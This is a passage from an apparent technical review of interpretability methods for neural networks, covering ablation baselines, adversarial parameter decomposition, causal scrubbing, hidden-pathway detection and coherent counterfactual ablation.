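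*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether low loss identifies the better circuit. It compares pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models, including the GPT-2 name task. For each pair, it checks whether the circuit that diverged less from the full model on one set of prompts also behaved more like the model on another set. The measure of behaviour is how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, on the year-comparison task, a valid one. All of the comparisons use resample ablation.

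One of their four search methods, Edge-SP, learns a mask by optimisation, as the pruning algorithm for sparse models does. When pairs of its circuits were compared by divergence, the worse circuit ranked higher in 13.2% of pairs under resample ablation, 18.8% under mean ablation and 42.9% under zero ablation. Choosing at random would give about 50% if there were no ties. In the pairs that were misranked under zero ablation, the worse circuit's behavioural score was on average 11.75 percentage points lower.

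These figures support Drori's doubts about zero ablation, though the behavioural test itself uses resampling, which gives the resampling baseline an advantage. Zero ablation wasn't always worse than mean ablation, either. When Geng and colleagues compared the name circuit found by hand with altered versions of the same size, mean ablation favoured the worse circuit in 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation in only 3.9%.

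The performance of learned masks also varied by task. On an acronym-completion task, Edge-SP's circuits gave the model's answer only 33% of the time on average, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-ranking method did so 84% of the time. On the year-comparison task, however, Edge-SP had the highest average of the four methods, at 99.8%. Geng and colleagues limited Edge-SP to 300 training updates, so its poor acronym results may be partly due to insufficient training.

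To test whether the replaced signals caused the wrong rankings, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full model's values on some of the ablated connections. For 96 pairs, they found restorations that reversed the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough. This shows that the ranking can depend on a small part of what the ablation replaced. But restoring a connection both removes an artificial value and returns information about the input, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of spoofing and deletion.

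## Testing random and worst-case subsets instead of removing everything

A circuit can pass the usual test, which removes everything outside the circuit, because the effects of the removed components cancel. Suppose two of them contribute +5 and −5 to the logit of the right answer. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so the test doesn't detect them. Searches for small circuits in sparse models can exploit this.

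One remedy is to test other subsets too. If a researcher removes each of the two components independently with probability 1/2, exactly one remains half the time, and in those cases the logit shifts by 5. An optimiser that searches for the most damaging subset (an adversary) finds such a case every time.

Random subsets underestimate the worst case by more as the number of pairs grows. With 100 independent pairs, a random subset typically shifts the logit by about 35, because the positive and negative shifts partly cancel. An adversary can shift the logit by 500 by removing the negative member of every pair.

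### A stricter meaning of "unimportant"

Researchers have developed this idea mainly in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights but needn't match heads or neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and argued against simple ablation in the appendix.

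The goal is to divide the network into parts so that only a few are needed on any given input. A loose version of this condition is that the needed parts, run alone, give the same output as the whole network. Braun and colleagues show how a meaningless division can satisfy it. Suppose someone trains a separate specialist network for each task the original can do, without regard to how the original works, and defines one last part as the original weights minus the sum of the specialists' weights. The parts then add up to the original weights, and a single specialist is enough for each task, but we learn nothing from the specialists about how the original network works.

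The stricter condition is

f(x | Σ m(c) P(c)) ≈ f(x | θ),

where θ is the original weight vector, P(c) is part c and m(c) is the fraction of it that remains. The fraction is 1 for every needed part, and the condition must hold for every choice of fractions between 0 and 1 for the others. The specialists fail, because one specialist plus half of another and a third of the remainder is unlikely to be a working network.

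*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the condition also lets explanations of single inputs be combined. If the parts in set S₁ are enough for input x₁ and those in S₂ are enough for x₂, then the two sets together must work for both inputs, because adding S₂ to S₁ only restores parts that don't affect the answer to x₁, and the same holds in reverse for x₂. The loose condition doesn't guarantee this. S₁ might leave out both members of the +5 and −5 pair while S₂ contains only one of them, and combining the sets would then spoil the answer to x₁.

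There are too many combinations of parts to check them all, so Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate each part's importance. They kept the highest-ranked parts and trained the division into parts so that those kept reproduced the original output. They acknowledge that gradients can be misleading, and their method often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution even in toy networks.

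### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. They also made the parts much smaller. In the earlier method, each part was a full set of weights and used as much memory as the whole network. They instead write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

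Each subcomponent of a matrix measures how strongly its input points along one direction, V, and outputs a proportional amount along another direction, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which matters because networks seem to perform more computations in a layer than it has dimensions.

For each input, a small neural network attached to each piece predicts its causal importance, g, a number from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

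m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always remains whole. One with g = 0 can keep any fraction of its strength, and one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5%.

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance networks together to minimise

(mismatch between the summed pieces and the original weights) + β₁ × (output error with random masks in every layer) + β₂ × (output error with random masks in one layer at a time) + β₃ × Σ gᵖ.

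The last term, with p above zero, penalizes importance. Without it, the method could give every piece an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

If both members of the cancelling pair have g = 0, the logit shifts by 5 × (m₁ − m₂), and the average squared shift is 25/6, or about 4.2. Setting both importances to 1 eliminates this error but adds 2β₃ to the loss. If β₃ is small compared with β₁, training therefore marks both members as important, even though removing them together would do no harm. If β₃ is too large, the error remains after training. Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar failure in one toy network, where too large a β₃ pushed importances below 1 and made the output less accurate.

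The method's clearest results come from a network that compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix serves one feature, so the correct pieces are known in advance. With 20 pieces available, the method used five and left the rest close to zero. In this network and a larger one that compresses 40 features into ten numbers, the learned pieces pointed in the right directions to three decimal places, and their lengths were on average within about 1% of the true values. The earlier method made them about 10% too short.

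Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a matrix that copies the compressed numbers. The method correctly found two more pieces for this matrix in the smaller network, while the earlier method failed.

Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, and their output matrix into 50 pieces that all act together. The earlier method had split the output matrix by function, which Bushnaq and colleagues now consider a mistake. They hadn't known the right answer for that matrix in advance, so this result is weaker evidence than the compression results. In versions that spread the neurons over two or three layers, the results also depended on the random seed.

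Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Separate importance networks suit text poorly because they assign the same importance to both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". Christensen and Riggs also caution that ablations aren't truly causal, since parts of a model interact.

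### Adding an adversary

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers report that training with random masks alone was not enough at this scale, because an adversary could still find masks under which the model did worse than chance at matching the original. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, trains with both random and adversarial masks, weighted equally.

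The adversary leaves the importances alone and controls only r:

1. It starts with a value of r for every piece.
2. The masked model processes a batch of text, and the adversary measures how far its predictions diverge from the original model's.
3. It calculates how the divergence would change with each r and moves every r in the direction that increases it.
4. It resets any r outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit, and repeats from step 2.

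Restarting the adversary for every batch would slow training, so it keeps its values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. For evaluation, it starts afresh and takes many more steps. The researchers worry that the carried-over values could get stuck, which would make the decomposition look more robust than it is.

The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. At each token position, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero, so the masks could weaken or remove about 98% of the pieces in use. The table gives the loss on ordinary text. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

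| What happens to the unimportant pieces | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not decomposed | 2.71 | 100% |
| All remain | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each keeps a random fraction | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| None remain | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Removing all the unimportant pieces does more damage than applying random masks, which leave half of each piece in place on average. Complete removal is therefore a demanding test for missing information, though it is poor at detecting cancellation.

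The decomposition matches the original model less closely the longer the adversary searches for masks. The divergence from the original model is 0.24 with random masks. With adversarial masks, it is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches find masks that make the model confidently wrong. The researchers say the decomposition isn't as robust as they would like.

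### A comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a simpler network that imitates an MLP layer using few active units. Replacing all four MLP layers with transcoders is another joint intervention, and errors in one replacement affect the input to the next. When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition added less loss than transcoders at the same sparsity, under three different ways of counting active units.

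That comparison favours the decomposition, because the decomposition is trained on the model's final output while transcoders usually learn to imitate each layer separately. The researchers therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, and the decomposition no longer clearly did better. Transcoders that always received clean inputs from the original model added as little as 0.18 to the loss, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition.

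However, the transcoders were sensitive to changes in their inputs. Those trained on clean inputs added 2.9 to 3.5 to the loss when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Those trained with these errors present added 1.6 to 2.2 when they received clean inputs. This second group had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, so they worked well only as a set. The decomposition added about the same loss in every condition.

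Some of this stability comes directly from training, which had already masked some matrices and not others. The researchers consider a slightly higher loss the expected result of not compensating for one particular pattern of errors.

### Pruning for one behaviour

Even 205 pieces per position are too many to study by hand, so the researchers also looked for the pieces behind single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers kept the pieces fixed and used three methods to train new importances for this prediction alone, each producing a circuit. The table shows the probability of "her" when they removed the pieces outside each circuit, masked them at random, or let an adversary choose the masks.

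| Masks during the search | Pieces kept | Complete removal | Random masks | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances alone | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Random masks can miss serious omissions, as the six-piece circuit shows. Four of its pieces carry the gender of "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The circuit looks convincing, and under complete removal it also works for "The lady lost her crown". It passes the random test too, despite its omissions.

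According to the researchers, the six pieces are enough to make "her" likely but don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Removing everything else disables those pathways, but the adversary can restore the most harmful ones. The larger circuit presumably includes many of the pieces that normally suppress these pathways.

In another example, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing certain layer 1 attention pieces from the full model reduces this to 0.015, so they matter. The researchers then removed the same kind of pieces from a circuit of 158. When they also removed everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which would wrongly suggest that the attention pieces are irrelevant. With adversarial masks outside the circuit, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

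This is good evidence that complete removal can hide important components, but it doesn't mean the larger circuits are complete. The 150-piece circuit still falls short of the full model against an adversary that takes only four steps. Under complete removal, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with the full model's 0.586. One likely reason is that the search rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the original predictions. The researchers mention matching the predictions as an alternative, which would penalise the overshoot.

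Adversarial masks also make a circuit less likely to pass the test only because of normalisation. Removing other components can shrink the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies the output of a small circuit. If the circuit succeeds only because of this magnification, an adversarial mask can restore a large, unrelated component, which returns the divisor to its usual size and removes the magnification.

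The strict condition guarantees that the kept pieces are sufficient whatever combination of the others is removed, but not that they include every backup. Suppose two pieces both supply a value of 5, and a later component takes the larger value. If a circuit keeps one of them, removing any fraction of the other changes nothing, so the circuit passes even against a perfect adversary. A penalty on importance will then favour dropping the backup.

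### Limiting the adversary

An adversary who can choose any set of components to ablate can also break a good circuit. Theoretical models of networks that pack many computations into the same neurons predict that computations not in use still add a little noise. This noise is harmless as long as its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary could remove all the negative ones so that the positive ones add up.

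For example, suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, with signs that vary independently from input to input. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. An adversary that chooses a separate mask for each input can keep only the positive contributions and raise the sum to about 50.

The solution in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is to make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in an evaluation batch. In the example, a mask tuned to one input changes the total on any other input by only about 0.7. If the adversary tries to raise the average total over a large batch of B inputs, the best it can do is about

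10,000 × 0.01 / √(2πB).

This is 3.5 for a batch of 128, and it falls further as the batch grows. But if a pair contributes +5 and −5 on every input, one shared mask shifts every logit by 5 at any batch size. Sharing a mask therefore directs the adversary towards systematic faults.

The restriction also fits how people want to use a decomposition. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology makes one change and applies it to every later input. That change would be very unlikely to match the noise on a particular text, and if it did, the model's output would get worse only on that text.

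The adversary needs different restrictions in training and in pruning. During training, it has separate mask values for each place in the batch, but new text fills those places at every step, so it is hard to tune the masks to any one text. When the researchers prune for a single prompt, they have no batch to share a mask across, so they let the adversary control only the pieces that the original decomposition marked as important on that prompt and mask the rest at random. The test therefore depends partly on whether the original decomposition identified the right pieces.

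Sharing doesn't eliminate noise entirely, as the figure of 3.5 shows, so noise could contribute to the collapse after 160 steps. Systematic faults probably contribute too, because damage to only a few texts could hardly produce an average divergence of 25.3 over 128 texts. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations and inputs that people are likely to use. They suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

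Requiring robustness also constrains the network that predicts the importances. In the language model experiment, a single transformer predicts them for all the pieces. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain, and unlike that model, it can use words after the current position. Such a powerful network might choose a convenient set of pieces for each input, much as a specialist is chosen for each task in the counterexample. If it did, other combinations of pieces should fail, but training can prevent such choices only to the extent that the adversary finds those failures.

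The masks may be stricter than necessary when a mechanism consists of several rank-one pieces. The adversary can weaken each piece separately, whereas someone studying the mechanism would remove it as a whole. The researchers group pieces into larger components only after training.

Different training runs also find different pieces. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with new random seeds, the average similarity between each piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28. Identical pieces would score 1, and untrained pieces score 0.01. The researchers suggest that many ways of dividing the same weights may be equally faithful. If so, passing the adversarial test wouldn't show that a decomposition is the one true set of mechanisms.

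### Whether the masks create unnatural states

A masked model has weights that the original never had, so its internal states can be unnatural. The adversary also searches for harmful masks, so it could succeed by activating a hidden pathway instead of exposing an omission. If researchers applied the same test to a circuit of attention heads, they couldn't tell from a failure which of these had happened.

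Training the decomposition is a possible solution. A model's heads are fixed, but a weight matrix can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways, and training aims to find one where removing unneeded pieces doesn't affect the output. Ideally, an unneeded piece reads a direction that the current input doesn't use, so its output is zero and masking it by any amount leaves the internal state unchanged. Unlike retraining the model, this preserves the original weights.

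The masks still involve a choice of baseline. The researchers say that working with weights avoids choosing a replacement for each activation, but multiplying a piece by zero amounts to zero-ablating its output. The usual objection to zero ablation is that it may remove a constant signal that later components rely on. In this method, a piece that supplies such a signal should count as important.

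In the bracket example, removing all but one of the circuit's layer 3 attention output pieces from the full model lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the remaining one essentially destroys the prediction. The researchers think this last piece mainly sets the typical size of activations. The strict condition therefore includes components that keep the model's internal states normal, even if they carry little information about the task.

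In practice, the masks change internal states. The mean squared error in the language model's hidden activations was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with the importances themselves as masks. Penalizing this error during training reduced it only to 0.33 with random masks. The researchers don't want to eliminate the error completely, because they expect some of it to be noise from unused computations that doesn't affect the output. That is plausible, but these figures don't show how much of the change is harmless.

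## Replacement states the network could have produced itself

Random and adversarial masks test many subsets, but they still put the network in states that no input would produce. Another approach restricts the intervention so that the network ends up in, or close to, a state it could have reached on its own. Researchers have tried methods ranging from choosing donor inputs more carefully to changing the input until the chosen neurons switch off.

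### Donors that agree on what matters

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, takes replacement outputs only from donors that are equivalent to the original input under the hypothesis being tested. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A records whether the first is above 3, B records whether the second is above 3, and D combines the two results with "or". Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

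If this is right, replacing A's output on (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4) should do no harm, because the first number is above 3 in both. C's output can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement of this kind in a single run, working backwards from the model's output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. For each important component that feeds the current one, draw a donor that gives this component the same value as the reference input does, according to the hypothesis.
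3. Make the donor the new reference for that component, and repeat the procedure for the components that feed it, until the recursion reaches the input.
4. Draw one random donor for all the unimportant components that feed the current one, and use their outputs on it.
5. Compute the current component's output from this mixture and pass it forward.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which D should be "yes". The donor for D could be (8, 0, 4), for which D is also "yes". A must then get an input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and B must get one whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 1, 6). D therefore combines A's response to one input with B's response to another.

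The researchers average the loss over many such runs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the normal one, and 0% means it does as badly as a model whose answers have been shuffled between inputs.

Resampling methods use donors instead of zeros or means partly because a component's normal variation may matter. Redwood Research's appendix describes a model trained with dropout that normally uses component M2 but switches to a backup when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 would make it look irrelevant, while resampling it would give the model wrong information without activating the backup.

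### Why separate donors can still clash

The appendix also proves that, under the recursion, each component receives the values named in the hypothesis in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as in the dataset. For example, if A and B are never both "yes" in the data, D never receives two outputs that stand for "yes". The donors are otherwise as random as possible. But the proof covers only the values named in the hypothesis, and A's and B's real outputs may carry much other information.

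For example, suppose A outputs a + n and B outputs b − n, where a and b are the values in the hypothesis and n is something both components pick up from the input, such as the length of the text. If D adds the two outputs, n cancels. With separate donors, D receives a + b + n₁ − n₂, and the leftover n₁ − n₂ has twice the variance of n. The scrubbed model may fail even though the hypothesis is right about what A and B contribute to the answer.

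Separate donors can also make the scrubbed model do better than the real one. If both components add the same noise n, taking them from separate donors halves the variance of the noise in their sum. Redwood Research warns that an incomplete hypothesis can then get a high score.

Step 4 is a compromise, because the shared donor keeps the unimportant inputs consistent with each other but not with the important ones. If every unimportant component had its own donor, the result would depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the diagram shows an attention layer as one component or as a dozen heads. The researchers also want the mixed inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", though they aren't sure which correlations this requires.

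To test its most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research combined up to 51 inputs in one run. One attention head received 42 of them, one for each position in the sequence. Two less detailed versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, while the full one scored 72%. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways. That is plausible, but a more detailed hypothesis also allows more replacements, often several layers deep, so inconsistent mixtures could explain part of the lower score.

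In a two-layer language model without MLP layers, the simplest account of induction heads scored 35%. A revised account that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added other routes for information, scored 86%.

### False hypotheses that pass

A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis. In the appendix's example, a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute. On easy questions, it earns 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses and averages 0.5. On hard questions, it earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 20 for a wrong one, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0.

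Suppose the hypothesis is that the model computes the correct answer to every hard question. For a hard question whose answer is 1, half of the permitted donors are other hard questions with that answer, and half are easy questions on which the model happens to output 1. Whenever the donor is an easy question, the scrubbed model gets the hard question right. It averages 5 points on hard questions and 0.25 on easy ones, or about 2.6 overall, compared with the real model's 0.25. The hypothesis is false, but it scores well because the researcher used the correct answers to choose the donors.

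*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports a less contrived failure, in which scrubbing improves the model on some inputs and harms it on others, leaving the average loss normal. Comparing the scrubbed and normal outputs on each input would reveal this. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much, but doesn't know how to combine two hypotheses whose diagrams are incompatible.

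Causal scrubbing can also be slow, because the recursion follows every path through the diagram separately. If 20 important components each read the input and all earlier components, and the output reads all of them, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million.

In a later comment, one of the method's authors wrote that few people had built on it because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. The author thought the explanations really were bad, but regretted having assumed that the scores were easy to interpret. That is a fair concern, since a score of 72% could come from a missing mechanism or from donors that don't fit together.

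### Training an intervention to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues constrain the whole state at one place in the network. They use distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap between inputs, so they can add a training penalty for directions that produce unnatural states.

The penalty compares the intervened state ĥ with a target, h*. Suppose the intervention should change one variable to 3 and leave another at 5. The target is then the average state over natural inputs for which the variables are already 3 and 5. The counterfactual latent loss is

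½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ (ĥ · h*) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h*‖).

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues multiply this loss by a coefficient ε and add it to the usual loss, which measures whether the intervention produces the intended answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

They tested the method on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. Because the task involved continuous values, few inputs in the dataset had exactly the right combination, so they generated a matching input for each intervention. With small values of ε, the intervened states moved closer to natural ones and the interventions succeeded as often as before.

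A second test used artificial states with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The meaningful coordinates formed a grid of ten classes, which a small network learned to recognise. Grant and colleagues applied the loss separately to the part of the state that carries each variable and dropped the usual loss, so training didn't use the network's answers. The earth mover's distance between natural and intervened states along the meaningful coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual loss. The directions found this way controlled the network's answers about as well as those found with the usual loss, with accuracies of 99.9% and 99.7%.

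Directions learned this way also transferred better between closely and widely spaced classes. Across 30 training runs, distance from natural states explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group of classes. The runs also differed in their losses, so this doesn't show that distance alone caused the differences in accuracy.

Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and the remaining divergence may still activate a hidden pathway. The target is also imperfect, because an average of natural states can behave unlike any of them, as in the four-input example.

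The main limitation for ablation is that the method needs directions it can adjust. Someone who wants to ablate 100 particular attention heads can't switch to other heads if replacing these produces an unnatural state. A similar penalty might help when training the constants for optimal ablation, but Grant and colleagues didn't test this.

### Detecting success through the wrong mechanism

Researchers who can't guarantee a natural state can instead check whether the unnatural part affects the answer. Grant and colleagues propose isolating the part of the intervened state that falls outside the range of its natural neighbours, adding it to other natural states, and seeing whether the network's outputs change. Liu and Chen scored this check and their own on the hidden pathways they planted in language models.

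Each planted unit computes

max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, but an intervention that pushes the state further along u activates it. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. In some versions each unit wrote its own output, while in others it boosted one existing neuron, 64 neurons, or 128 neurons that could not leave their natural range.

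Their detection signal, hidden-pathway contribution, is the result of the range check, in which every later neuron must stay within its natural range. It equals

(lead of the chosen answer before − lead after) / (typical lead on natural prompts),

or zero if the lead doesn't shrink. For example, if the lead falls from 4 logits to 1 and natural prompts typically have a lead of 3, the signal is 1. An unnatural component that later neurons ignore gives a signal of zero.

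Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each later layer's activity towards the nearest natural combinations, to catch pathways in which only the combination of neuron values is unnatural. On such pathways, this raised the score from 0.59–0.70 to 0.73–0.85 (0.5 is chance) for both tasks in the two Pythia models and for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. But on the gendered-pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores for the check proposed by Grant and colleagues ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

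Liu and Chen also found that training an intervention can make it act through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, they trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range. When the trained intervention succeeded, most of the answer's lead came from the planted units in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and pathway. This supports the worry that optimal ablation, which also trains its replacement values, could activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

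A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely solved the problem in GPT-2, the only model on which it was tried. The share of successes that relied on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search could not use the directions that carry the normal signal, it still succeeded on 17–41% of prompts with the penalty, and 92–100% of those successes relied on planted units. The penalty therefore works when the normal mechanism is available. In a circuit test, ablation may have disabled that mechanism, and a penalty would then help least.

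The detection signal covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it would miss a pathway through attention. Later components may also compensate when the researcher restricts earlier ones.

### Moving the input until the neurons switch off

A stricter method guarantees that the intervened state satisfies all of the network's own equations. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, never overwrites a neuron. Coherent counterfactual ablation instead changes the input until the chosen neurons output zero:

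1. Run the network on the original input and add up the outputs of the chosen neurons.
2. Calculate how a small change in the input would affect each chosen neuron that is still active.
3. Find the smallest change in the input that lowers all of these neurons at the same rate. If none exists, use the change that comes closest.
4. Move the input a small step in that direction and run the network normally.
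5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sum reaches zero.

Step 3 moves the input in the direction J⁺u, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, the matrix of slopes from step 2, and u is the desired change in the chosen neurons. The method can get stuck where a neuron switches on or off, even if a suitable state exists elsewhere.

One of Bleher's test networks takes a point (x, y) and outputs which quadrant of the plane it is in. Four neurons in the first layer detect right, left, down and up, with outputs max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, −y) and max(0, y). Each of the four neurons in the second layer represents a quadrant. It adds the outputs of the two detectors that match its quadrant, subtracts 1.25 times the outputs of the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

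Suppose a researcher wants to ablate the quadrant 1 neuron at the point (2.41, 2), which is in quadrant 1. The neuron's output there is x + y, so the smallest change that lowers it reduces x and y equally, which takes the point to (0.41, 0). The down detector then switches on and the neuron's output becomes x + 1.25y, so the path bends slightly and ends at (0.25, −0.2).

| State | Right | Up | Down | Quadrant 1 neuron | Quadrant 4 neuron |
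|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.41 | 2 | 0 | 4.41 | 0 |
| Quadrant 1 neuron set to zero | 2.41 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherent ablation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |

Zero ablation changes only the chosen neuron, but no input produces the resulting combination of activations, and the network's output favors no quadrant. Coherent ablation ends in a state that some input does produce, but it changes both detectors that feed the neuron and switches on two others. The network then outputs "quadrant 4", which is correct for the new point but reveals little about what the quadrant 1 neuron contributed on the old one.

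### What Bleher's tests found

Bleher used the method to map which groups of neurons depend on each other. The procedure suppresses a group on 128 inputs and records every other neuron whose output changes by more than a small margin. It starts with single neurons and adds a neuron to a group only if earlier tests linked them.

The networks had seven or eight hidden neurons. In the two that Bleher built by hand, the links that appeared earliest during suppression matched the design. The map was larger in networks trained on the same task, with up to 365 linked groups, some of which had five neurons. The hand-built networks had at most 23 groups, with no more than three neurons in each.

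However, untrained networks gave maps of similar size. For one of the two architectures, five of their twelve maps were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant. Neurons with random weights also depend on the same inputs, so moving an input changes many of them together. A large map is therefore not evidence that training produced it.

The maps don't measure interactions the way the additivity ratio does either, because Bleher didn't compare a group's joint effect with the effects of its members. The procedure also misses some real combinations. For example, the quadrant 1 neuron combines "right" and "up", but the procedure never suppresses those two detectors together, because moving the point left doesn't affect "up" and moving it down doesn't affect "right".

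### Natural states and isolated changes

The quadrant example illustrates a general conflict. The input determines every neuron in the network, so a state is fully natural only if some input x′ produces all of it. An isolated change, on the other hand, leaves every component that doesn't depend on the ablated set C at its original value. If R stands for those other components, satisfying both conditions requires an input x′ with

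R(x′) = R(x) and C(x′) ≠ C(x).

This is possible only if C carries information that R lacks. The right detector meets this condition. Setting it to zero on (2.41, 2) gives exactly the state that the network has on (0, 2), because the other three detectors have the same values on both inputs. The quadrant 1 neuron doesn't meet it, because "right" and "up" already determine its value. Language models have many components with overlapping information, so this kind of failure is probably typical.

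The conflict is especially serious for circuit tests. On the name task, the researcher wants only the circuit to keep the information that Mary is the right answer. But if components outside the circuit normally carry this information too, no ordinary prompt produces a state in which only the circuit has it. A fully natural state would leave the answer available outside the circuit, and the test would no longer show whether the circuit is sufficient.

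At the other extreme, replacing the entire residual stream at one layer with its values from another prompt gives a natural state from that layer on. This shows that the stream carries the relevant information at that point, but not which component put it there. Counterfactual ablation with closely matched prompts is a practical compromise because it limits the inconsistency to the detail under study, though some inconsistency remains if both the ablated and the intact components carry that detail.

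### Applying these methods to language models

Bleher's procedure takes a lot of computation, mainly because it tests so many groups. With N neurons, the number of candidate groups of up to k + 1 neurons grows as Nᵏ⁺¹. Mapping one of the hand-built networks took about a minute on one processor. A single joint ablation would need only one path for each input, so the number of groups wouldn't be a problem.

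Text consists of separate tokens, so moving an input gradually would pass through embeddings that correspond to no text. The resulting states would satisfy the network's equations but would not be ordinary. There may also be no input that produces the desired outputs. The name circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's heads, each with an output of 64 numbers. Specifying all their outputs sets 7,552 conditions at each token position, but the input supplies only 768 numbers there, which is generally too few to meet them all.

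The broadest tests of natural-state interventions in language models come from work on removing concepts. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes information such as gender from a model's internal representations. It trains a classifier to detect the concept and calculates which change to the representation would weaken the classifier's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby natural representations vary. Each step moves the representation by at most a set fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.

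They tested this on 13 language models and three concepts, and report that it removed more of the concept than earlier methods for the same loss of other information. But they edited single representations and used classifiers to measure what remained, so the experiments don't show how a model behaves after many simultaneous edits. Editing hundreds of head outputs separately could also recreate the disc problem, with each output natural on its own but the combination unnatural.

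Causal scrubbing comes closest to a large joint ablation, because it replaces outputs throughout the network in one run. Redwood Research applied it to the two-layer language model and also tried it on the name task. One author called the results on the name task "mediocre". Causal scrubbing preserves only the relations named in the hypothesis, so it doesn't guarantee a natural state. None of these methods has yet kept a language model's internal state natural while hundreds of its components were ablated together.
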